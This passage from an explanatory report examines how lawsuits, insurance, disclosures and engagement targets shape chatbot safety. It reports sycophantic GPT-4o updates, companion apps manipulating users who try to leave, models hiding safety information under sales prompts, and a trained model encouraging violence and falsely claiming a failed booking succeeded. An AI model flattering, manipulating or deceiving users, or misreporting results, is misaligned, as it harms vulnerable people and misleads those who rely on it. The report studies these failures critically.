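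A deception case avoids some of the difficulties that the families face. The state generally doesn't need to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, only that the company made misleading claims. Such a case comes close to punishing the kind of cheating that Klein and Leffler described, except that the state does the punishing instead of disappointed customers. A developer can comply either by making the chatbot safer or by no longer saying that it is safe.

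More suits may follow. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reported that several states had sent the company a subpoena. The timing may have given the states some leverage, because OpenAI had just filed confidentially to sell shares and would have to tell investors about any serious claim.

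| Case | Main allegation | Last known status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine* and the coordinated California cases | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or reinforced delusions | 33 cases pending before one San Francisco judge |
| Federal murder-suicide case | ChatGPT's design fed a user's delusions | Allowed to proceed in April 2026 alongside the state case |
| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case |
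| *Garcia* and similar suits | Character.AI's chatbots harmed children | Settlement announced in January 2026, amounts undisclosed |
| Eight state attorneys general | OpenAI misled consumers about safety | Filed on 14 October 2026 and still at an early stage |
| State of Florida | Similar concerns to the eight states' | Filed in June 2026 and pending |

The Character.AI settlements may have taken some time to complete, because Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group representing several of the families, still listed *Garcia* and a Texas case as active in February. The Florida State University and murder-suicide cases matter most for violence, because they would help establish whether a developer owes anything to the people its users attack.

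Without a public verdict, any estimate of the total is guesswork, but simple arithmetic gives a rough scale. If OpenAI paid $10 million in each of the 33 coordinated cases, the bill would be $330 million, a one-time cost of 41 cents for each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The states' claims could grow faster, because consumer laws often set a penalty for each violation. A penalty of $10,000 for each of 100,000 misled customers would total $1 billion in a single state. Courts rarely go that far, but a developer has to consider the possibility when it settles.

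These lawsuits probably influence OpenAI's decisions more than their expected cost alone would. Lawyers for the families can demand internal messages about what OpenAI knew, and executives have to testify. A company preparing to sell shares wants to avoid both.

### What insurers charge and what they exclude

An insurance premium could turn all this uncertainty into one number. If $p$ is the yearly chance of a claim, $L$ the average payment and $\lambda$ the insurer's margin for expenses and profit, the premium is

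$$P = (1+\lambda)\,p\,L.$$

If an insurer sees a 3% chance each year of a $100 million claim and adds a 40% margin, the developer pays a premium of $4.2 million a year. If better testing halved the chance of a claim, and the insurer could verify it, the premium would fall by $2.1 million. The developer would save that money immediately, whether or not a scandal happened. Premiums would also give outsiders an estimate of the risk from insurers, who lose money when they are wrong.

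For chatbots, insurers have too few past claims to estimate $p$. Suppose an insurer has covered 20 similar companies for a year without a claim. The yearly chance of one could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%,$$

which would justify a premium of almost $20 million for the same $100 million of cover. The insurer has no good way to choose between that and a premium close to zero. Its risks are also connected. Car crashes happen more or less independently, so an insurer with a million drivers can predict its costs, but one faulty model can cause claims against thousands of deployers in the same week.

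Insurers have responded partly by excluding AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses for use from January 2026 under which general liability policies don't cover injuries arising from generative AI. Specialist insurers sell separate AI cover, but usually for failures that a client can define and measure in advance, such as inaccurate output.

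The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. The trade press has begun to treat violence as one of these risks. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* presented the *Killer Apps* results to insurers as an emerging exposure.

An exclusion can strengthen or weaken the financial incentive. A large deployer that loses its cover has to pay for harm itself, which gives it a reason to choose a safer model or demand a promise of compensation from the developer. A small deployer with few assets may carry on uninsured, for the reasons Shavell gave. Exclusions also remove the only party that would have inspected the deployer's safeguards before a claim.

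Even if every insurer published its premiums, they would leave out part of the harm, because an insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay. If the law gives the victims of an attack no claim against the developer, the risk that its chatbot will encourage such an attack adds nothing to the premium.

### Which AI harms appear in company filings

Listed companies in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so their filings give some idea of which harms they expect to pay for. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares the warnings in 18,229 filings from 328 companies with 9,001 AI incidents recorded in three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026.

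The researchers matched incidents to filings by type of risk rather than by wording, since a company writing in January can't describe an accident that happens in June. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model agreed well with a human, with a kappa of 0.92. The researchers then checked whether the company had already named that type of risk when the incident began, and whether it named it in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself. For 1,901 incidents, there were filings from both before and after the incident.

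| Did the company disclose that type of risk? | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 44.5% |
| Only after | 5.2% |
| Only before | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 50.0% |

This test is generous because it counts a general warning as disclosure. Gemini told a student to die in November 2024, and the incident counts as disclosed because Alphabet had warned that its AI might produce harmful content. Only 1% of the incidents led a company to revise a warning so that it referred to what had happened, and companies themselves reported only 1.7% of them.

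Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes of self-driving cars, false answers and security holes. They did so for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, surveillance and damage to the news media. Companies that disclose more risks will match more incidents by chance, so the researchers estimated this effect by shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents 1,000 times. Companies had given prior warnings for 62% of system failures, compared with 54% expected by chance, and for 1% of social harms, compared with 29% expected by chance.

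Allmendinger and colleagues explain the gap by accountability: companies warn investors about a harm when someone can hold them liable for it. A passenger hurt in a crash or a person whose privacy was violated can sue, but disinformation harms the public as a whole, and hardly anyone can prove a personal loss in court. Fraud supports this explanation. Companies failed to disclose the relevant risk in 42% of incidents in which criminals misused their systems, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

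The gap between social harms and system failures depends partly on how finely the researchers sorted the risks. Filings rarely use phrases like "harm to the information ecosystem", but many warn that a chatbot may be inaccurate. When the researchers used seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, the share of social harms that companies never disclosed fell from 98% to 58%, while the figure for system failures stayed at 33%, so the gap narrowed from 65 percentage points to 25.

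Companies also seem to follow fashion when they disclose risks. Most began to mention AI harms after ChatGPT appeared, whether or not they had had an incident themselves. Companies disclosed a type of risk for the first time on 972 occasions, and only 6% of these came within a year of the company's own incident of that type. That figure ought to be higher if companies updated their warnings as they learned what harm cost them. The researchers also couldn't observe costs, so an undisclosed harm may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have kept the cost quiet.

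The accountability explanation implies that warnings about attacks by chatbot users should become common and specific if victims' families start to win in court. Regulators could have the same effect without any lawsuit. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the European Union can fine very large platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Based on Google's 2025 revenue of $402 billion, its maximum fine would be about $24 billion, more than 70 times the imagined $330 million bill for all the coordinated ChatGPT cases.

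The study covers only companies that file with the American securities regulator, so it leaves out the developers that matter most here. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any of the companies covered except Alphabet. Anthropic's first prospectus does not fit the explanation well. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warns in it that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a harm would affect everybody, and no court could collect damages for it. But warning investors costs a company very little, and it offers some protection if they later sue for having been misled.

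## Measuring whether engagement targets make chatbots less safe

The engagement incentive can cancel out a developer's reasons to prevent harmful outputs. In the earlier worked example, a developer that lost a dollar of usage for every dollar it spent on safety ended up with twice as many harmful events. Real developers face this trade-off only if the replies that keep people using a chatbot are less safe than other replies.

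### How a thumbs-up changes a model

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a bad plan, the chatbot praises it, and the user clicks thumbs-up or returns the next day. The developer can use that information to train the model or to decide which version to release.

Training steers the model towards replies that score highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Let user approval have a weight of $w$ and everything else a weight of $1-w$. If users prefer the agreeable reply by an amount $A$, and the other signals prefer the candid reply by an amount $B$, training pushes the model towards agreement when

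$$wA > (1-w)B, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w > \frac{B}{A+B}.$$

For a bad business idea, users might rate praise 0.3 higher than candour, while the other signals score candour only 0.1 higher ($B$ = 0.1). The model then learns to flatter once user approval counts for more than 25% of the score. If the user wants approval for an attack, $B$ should be much larger, and at 0.9 it raises the threshold to 75%. So if a developer gradually gives user approval more weight, the model should start to flatter users long before it endorses violence. But this protection depends on the other signals detecting the danger. If the user only hints at an attack and the safety signal mostly misses it, $B$ might be 0.05 and the threshold 14%.

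A developer that never trains on ratings can still unintentionally make its chatbot more sycophantic by choosing between finished versions. Suppose five versions of an update differ in how sycophantic they are and in how many users return the next day, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.5. On average, the version with the highest return rate will be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in return rate and about 0.58 above the mean in sycophancy. If the developer builds the next five versions from that version and chooses the same way again, the increases add up.

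Some developers judge new versions mainly by engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model whose makers ran every update through an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users. They judged success mainly by how often people used the chatbot and how much they used it when they did, which doesn't show why people stayed.

### Reporting safety beside retention

The most direct way to measure the trade-off is to grade replies from both groups in every A/B test and report the safety scores beside retention, the share of users who come back. *SAGE* (2026) describes a mental-health chatbot whose developers did this over eight rounds of testing. They compared versions on next-day return, while an automated grader checked the messages for sycophancy and safety violations such as mishandling talk of suicide. A version that did worse on either check was ruled out,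 whatever its retention. In the fourth round, the developers rejected a version that had acceptable retention but was about five times as sycophantic as the control. They had designed it to be brief, which suggests that sycophancy can rise after a change that seems unrelated to flattery.

A test large enough to measure retention can be far too small to measure safety. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in next-day return from 40% to 40.4%, a developer needs about 240,000 users in each group. At GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000, detecting a 10% rise would take about 45 million graded replies from each group, and detecting even a doubling would take about 640,000. Developers could grade fewer replies by collecting real conversations in which the user seems to be in danger and having both versions of the chatbot write the next reply.

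An A/B test also can't show which change in an update made the chatbot less safe. To find out, a developer would train several copies of the same model on the same data, changing only the weight on user feedback, and test every copy on the same conversations. Some of these should involve users who want approval for something dangerous. If the copies endorse more dangerous ideas as the weight rises, the added weight on user feedback is the cause. OpenAI published no such comparison after the best-documented case of an engagement measure going wrong, so the evidence in that case comes from the company's own explanation and from its employees.

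### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2023, OpenAI hired a company to measure how often people used ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that this was controversial because OpenAI's researchers had cared about impressive demonstrations rather than audience size. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

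That month, engineers prepared many versions of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. They kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety and tried them on some users. Four employees said that a version called HH won because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought that it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and that its praise was excessive.

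OpenAI released HH anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users soon mocked it. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more serious reports. In one, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking out. In another, ChatGPT allegedly supported plans for terrorism. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began withdrawing the update, a process that took about a day.

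OpenAI's explanation fits the mechanism closely. The company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. In a shorter post from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

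OpenAI had safety tests that could stop a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. None measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI weighed good test scores and happy users against some testers' doubts and chose to launch. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over faults in behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

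The two accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew. The company said that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal testing, but then OpenAI left something important out of its account.

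Engagement may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing earlier that month. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to test for sycophancy, which it might have done if it had been less rushed.

An engagement measure helped cause the fault, and public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw the release. The people in the A/B test had liked HH, and neither account mentions users leaving after the release. Praise that pleases its recipient can look absurd to other readers, so the fault did OpenAI little harm until people began posting their conversations. The company then acted within three days, much as the reputational theory predicts.

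But OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that through the spring and summer, ChatGPT agreed with everything some people told it, and they came back for many hours a day, with devastating consequences. GG seems to have been less absurd than HH, and it drew less ridicule. Reputational pressure therefore led OpenAI to remove the version that embarrassed it but left a less conspicuous version of the same fault in use.

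### GPT-5 and the Code Orange

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It was less validating, pushed back against delusional thinking, and did better in outside tests. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend.

In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to the message, he said that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. By mid-October, Altman had announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose its personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic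 conversations with it. In 2021, OpenAI had banned other companies from using its models for adult content after seeing users of the companion app Replika become attached to their chatbots.

Turley connected the safer model with the loss of interest, so anyone trying to meet the 5% target for daily users had an obvious reason to make ChatGPT warmer. The target doesn't prove that OpenAI made ChatGPT less safe, because staff could have met it with faster answers or better code. The memo came after the first family had sued over a death, so the prospect of paying damages had not removed the engagement incentive.

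OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is probably true for most people, such as a programmer who returns because the code works, but the measure also counts a man who returns every day because ChatGPT tells him he has discovered a revolutionary formula. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but the study does show that more use isn't a reliable sign of benefit. OpenAI could answer the criticism better by reporting which kinds of conversation account for a rise in daily use, or by asking users a month later whether ChatGPT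 had helped.

### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

If people disliked sycophancy, competition would remove it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether people dislike it in three experiments with 2,405 participants (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

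People who talked to the agreeable version were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to correct the problem.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about engagement. The 13% figure describes what people expected to do, not what they did. The experiment also compared the agreeable chatbot only with one that condemned people, which few would enjoy. The researchers didn't include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

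*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) partly fills that gap. In one of its studies, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice. A developer that offered only candid chatbots would therefore disappoint many users, although 45% preferred the neutral or challenging chatbot.

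*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found no sign that sycophancy keeps people talking. Participants rated the most objective chatbot lower for respect than the most sycophantic one (an average of 3.66 versus 4.47) and were less satisfied with it. Yet they exchanged slightly more messages per discussion with the objective chatbot (3.57 versus 3.28). The unmodified chatbot, which was already quite sycophantic, had the highest satisfaction and trust. If these results hold in real use, training on user ratings is more likely to encourage sycophancy than training on conversation length. But the discussions were short and took place in a study, so they are weak evidence about whether users would return the next day.

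Opinion outside the lab is also divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 9.5% expressed serious concern, for instance that ChatGPT validated harmful thoughts. About 10% were positive, some because users found the support therapeutic.

None of this tests whether people planning violence prefer a chatbot that approves, though it would be surprising if they didn't. Cheng and colleagues come closest. They gave 11 models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including self-harm, and report that the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that explicitly took a side, on average. A typical model gave about 1,430 such replies, so explicit endorsements made up roughly 10% of all its replies. These figures show that the models approved of conduct they should have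 questioned, but not how often they would endorse an attack, because many of the statements concerned selfish or irresponsible behaviour rather than violence.

### Keeping people who want to leave

Companion apps depend on long conversations more than general chatbots do, because many earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how such apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model posed as the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times on each of six apps. Five of the apps replied manipulatively in an average of 37% of cases, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and was the only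 app of the six without premium add-ons, which fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, although one app can't prove it.

The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the real apps, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment with a more neutral version of the polite farewell, 1,137 other people each read one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

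| Reply to the user's goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer before the user goes | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
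| Claim that the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

People stayed because the hint made them curious or, in some cases, because the cruder replies made them angry enough to argue, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave. This undermines the argument that people stay because a chatbot is useful to them, at least for the few minutes after a goodbye.

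The last column matters more for the claim that reputation keeps companies careful. People said they would punish an app for grabbing or begging, but not for the hint, which kept them chatting longest. A company that tests many replies and keeps those with high engagement and few complaints would end up using the hint, so the reputational incentive would make the manipulation subtler instead of ending it.

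These replies don't endorse violence, and their connection to it is indirect. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations, so keeping a suicidal or angry user talking is risky. In the donated logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Romantic messages may have prolonged the conversations, or the most attached users may have been likely both to express romantic interest and to keep talking.

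### Training models on approval

Researchers have to train a model on user feedback to find out whether that feedback can teach it to endorse violence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to write more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the low-rated ones.

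In one setting, simulated users described a harmful desire to a chatbot therapist and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage violence, drug abuse and theft, and to give advice on how to carry them out. In another setting, users asked for help with a booking that failed because of a technical error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when told about the error.

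Nobody expects most real users to reward encouragement of violence. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit and had the rest prefer sound advice. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harm almost exclusively with them. Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 0.5 and lowers everyone else's by 0.5. Encouraging everyone changes the average rating by

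$$0.02 \times 0.5 - 0.98 \times 0.5 = -0.48,$$

while encouraging only the vulnerable users raises it by 0.01. That gain is small, but training can still find it.

Such a fault is hard to detect. When 2% of users were exploitable, the model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training. Ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it supplied up to 75% of the training examples, although it improved the scores on those tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the trained model began talking users out of the trip instead of lying to them.

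This is the strongest experimental evidence that training on approval can produce an extreme failure, and it applies directly to violence, but it doesn't show how often such failures happen. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, and the models were small. The largest had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A real developer would combine user ratings with other reward signals, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Still, the April update shared two features with the experiment. It added a new signal from user ratings, and there was no test designed to catch that signal's effect on vulnerable people.

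Competition for an audience might have similar effects even if the audience doesn't ask for anything harmful. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. After training, one model's posts beat its untrained version's posts in 57.5% of comparisons, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

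The result most relevant to violence is weak. El and Zou report that posts encouraging harmful behaviour became 16% more common with one model, rising from 1.6% to 1.9%, and 40% more common with the other, rising from 1.0% to 1.4%. Each test covered 1,024 news stories, so these increases amount to about three and four extra posts, which could easily be due to chance. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, sex, education and income instead of biographies, such posts became 6% less common on average. Misleading sales pitches and populist election messages became more common with both audiences.

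The simulated audience was fairly realistic, at least for sales. Real people preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulation's prediction. El and Zou note that real users might also notice false claims and penalise them, which would weaken the effect.

### Sales instructions in the system prompt

Deployers can create the same conflict without training the model, by adding a commercial goal to the system prompt. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, tested eight models in 32 scenarios involving health, finance, law, travel and shopping. In each scenario, the most profitable products were also the most likely to harm the customer. The system prompts ranged from neutral to an order to treat revenue as the only measure and leave out any warning that might delay the purchase. Prompts in between told the model to help customers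 find suitable products and to meet sales targets. Another model played the customer, and a third scored the harm from 1 to 10, with 7 or more counting as a catastrophic failure.

| Model | Catastrophic failures under the strongest instructions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% |
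| Grok 4.1 | 41% |

Six of the eight models often hid or invented safety information. Grok told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, and Gemini assured a diabetic that a product high in sugar was perfectly safe. The models were no more careful when the possible harm was more serious, and five were less careful. Mistral Large had one of its worst conversations with a neutral prompt, so commercial pressure wasn't always necessary for a model to fail.

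Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations and also had the best result. To check for bias towards Claude models, Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score conversations from related scenarios, and both rated Claude models safer by similar margins. Human scores on 100 conversations also agreed well with Claude's. The gap between models is therefore probably real, which suggests that a developer can train a model to resist a deployer's worst instructions, though most of these developers apparently hadn't done so.

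No scenario involved violence, and a shop has nothing to gain by encouraging it. The closest commercial case is a companion app whose system prompt tells the chatbot to keep the user talking and always take the user's side. Researchers could test the effect of those instructions by running the scenarios from *Killer Apps* twice on each model, once with a neutral prompt and once with the instructions, and comparing how often the model endorses the attack.

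## Testing whether pressure changed what developers did

Lost users, lawsuits and bad headlines make chatbots safer only if developers change something in response. Developers often announce safeguards soon after a scandal, as xAI did when it restricted Grok's image tools, but they also replace their models every few months even when there has been no scandal. To attribute a safeguard to a scandal, a researcher has to estimate what the developer would have done anyway.

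### Comparing a developer with its past and with its rivals

In a before-and-after design, the researcher runs the same test on a chatbot before and after a scandal. Any fall in the failure rate includes the effect of everything else that changed between the tests, above all better models. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that the research group Transluce found improvement across chatbots. If one developer's chatbot handles suicidal users better after a lawsuit, the change may only reflect that general trend.

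Before-and-after comparisons are most convincing when little time passes between the pressure and the change. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update three days after completing the rollout, and no new law or research result could plausibly explain that. But a developer can do little in three days except undo its latest change. Retraining a model takes months, and a new law or research result in that time could also explain the change.

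Comparing several developers at the same time removes the trend they share. The company Mpathic tested six models on 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long and designed by clinicians. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest for safety and helpfulness, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). OpenAI had faced far more publicity over suicides than Anthropic, but Anthropic was probably already ahead for other reasons, so the result is weak evidence that pressure makes chatbots worse.

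Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. Suppose a scandal hits one developer but not another, and a researcher tests both developers' chatbots before and after it.

| | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with the scandal | 60% | 35% | −25 points |
| Rival | 50% | 40% | −10 points |

If both would have improved equally without the scandal, its effect was

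$$(35-60)-(40-50) = -25+10 = -15 \text{ points}.$$

With *n* tests in each of the four cells, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60(0.40)+0.35(0.65)+0.50(0.50)+0.40(0.60)}{n}}.$$

*Killer Apps* collected 72 responses per chatbot. At that size, an estimated 15-point improvement has a margin of about 23 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a 38-point improvement to an 8-point deterioration. Even if the scandal did cut failures by 15 points, a study this small would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 368 tests per cell, or roughly 1,470 in all. Reusing the same scenarios in every cell would also narrow the margin, because differences in their difficulty would partly cancel out.

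The assumption of equal improvement is harder to fix than the sample size. Researchers can check whether the two failure rates moved together before the scandal, but only if someone tested the older models before developers retired them. A new law may also apply to only one of the products. And scandals tend to happen when a chatbot's failure rate is unusually high. If a faulty update causes the scandal, the failure rate will probably fall afterwards even if the scandal has no effect on the company.

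Staff values are even harder to separate from commercial pressure. Safety staff may spend a year asking for a filter before a lawsuit leads their managers to pay for it. The lawsuit then caused the change, but it might have had no effect at a company without those staff.

### When rivals learn from the same scandal

Suppose better training methods cut every developer's failure rate by 5 points. The scandal leads the developer it hits to cut another 20 points and its rival to cut another 5. The totals are the same as in the table, so difference-in-differences still gives 15 points. But the scandal's true effect on the first developer was 20 points, and the estimate leaves out the 5-point cut it caused at the rival. If the scandal had led the rival to cut 20 points as well, the estimate would be zero.

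Comparing companies can miss the effect of commercial incentives when they work best and every developer learns from one company's disaster. One remedy is to compare topics. If a scandal concerns suicide, researchers can check whether chatbots' responses about suicide improved more than their responses about problems that attracted less attention.

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) allows a rough version of this comparison. The organisation, which advises families about technology, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. All four had become significantly better at responding to explicit statements about suicide and self-harm in single exchanges, but they still missed signs of psychosis, mania and eating disorders. When a tester posing as a teenager claimed to receive messages about the future that nobody else got, Gemini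 called the ability remarkable.

The improvement was concentrated on suicide, which suggests that developers worked on the subject that had brought lawsuits and headlines. Better models alone should have produced a more even improvement. The concentration may also reflect new laws, staff concern, or that a direct statement about suicide is easier to recognise than a delusion. All four chatbots got worse in long conversations, as we would expect if developers had fixed the failures that are easiest to demonstrate.

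### Was GPT-5 safer than the model it replaced?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The CCDH, the campaign group behind *Killer Apps*, then tested it on requests about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. Kaun reports that 53% of its responses contained harmful content, compared with 43% for its predecessor. GPT-5 also offered follow-up prompts 99% of the time, compared with 9% for its predecessor. These prompts could keep a vulnerable user talking.

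Other testers found the opposite. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Stanford psychiatrists thought GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, and that a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that it did much better in simulated crises.

Chance could explain part of the disagreement. Futurism reports that the CCDH counted 63 harmful responses out of 120 for GPT-5, while the other model's 43% rate corresponds to 52. The gap of 9 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points if the two sets of responses are independent. Since both models received the same requests, a paired test would be more sensitive. It would find a significant difference if the two models' results differed on no more than 31 of the 120 requests.

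But both findings could be right, because the CCDH asked directly for harmful material, while the psychiatrists checked whether the chatbot recognised symptoms and gave suitable advice. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which means offering whatever help it classifies as safe instead of refusing outright. A model trained this way could be better at recognising distress and also more likely to answer a request that GPT-4o would have refused.

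The two groups also tested different products. OpenAI objected that the CCDH had used the developer interface and tested GPT-5 before an update on 3 October. Common Sense Media tested the app after that update, using teenagers' accounts with parental controls. Experts also apply different standards. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to see whether they agreed, and presents their disagreement as a major flaw in safety testing.

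MIT's published study, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), can't show whether GPT-5 was safer than the earlier GPT-4o, because it compared GPT-5 only with Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Euryale. GPT-5 did relatively well in the study's 2,160 scenarios, which were based on real cases of harm, including homicide and suicide. But GPT-5 also helped to write the scenarios, and a smaller version of it graded the replies, which may have favoured OpenAI's model.

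OpenAI's own figures for the October update show a much larger improvement. The Decoder reports that compliance with the company's guidelines rose from 27% to 92% on difficult conversations about psychosis and similar problems, and from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm. But the company chose cases that its existing models handled badly, which exaggerates the improvement. Suppose a model fails each case 30% of the time at random, and testers keep only the cases it failed. The recorded failure rate on those cases is 100%, but it would fall to about 30% if they ran the same model again.

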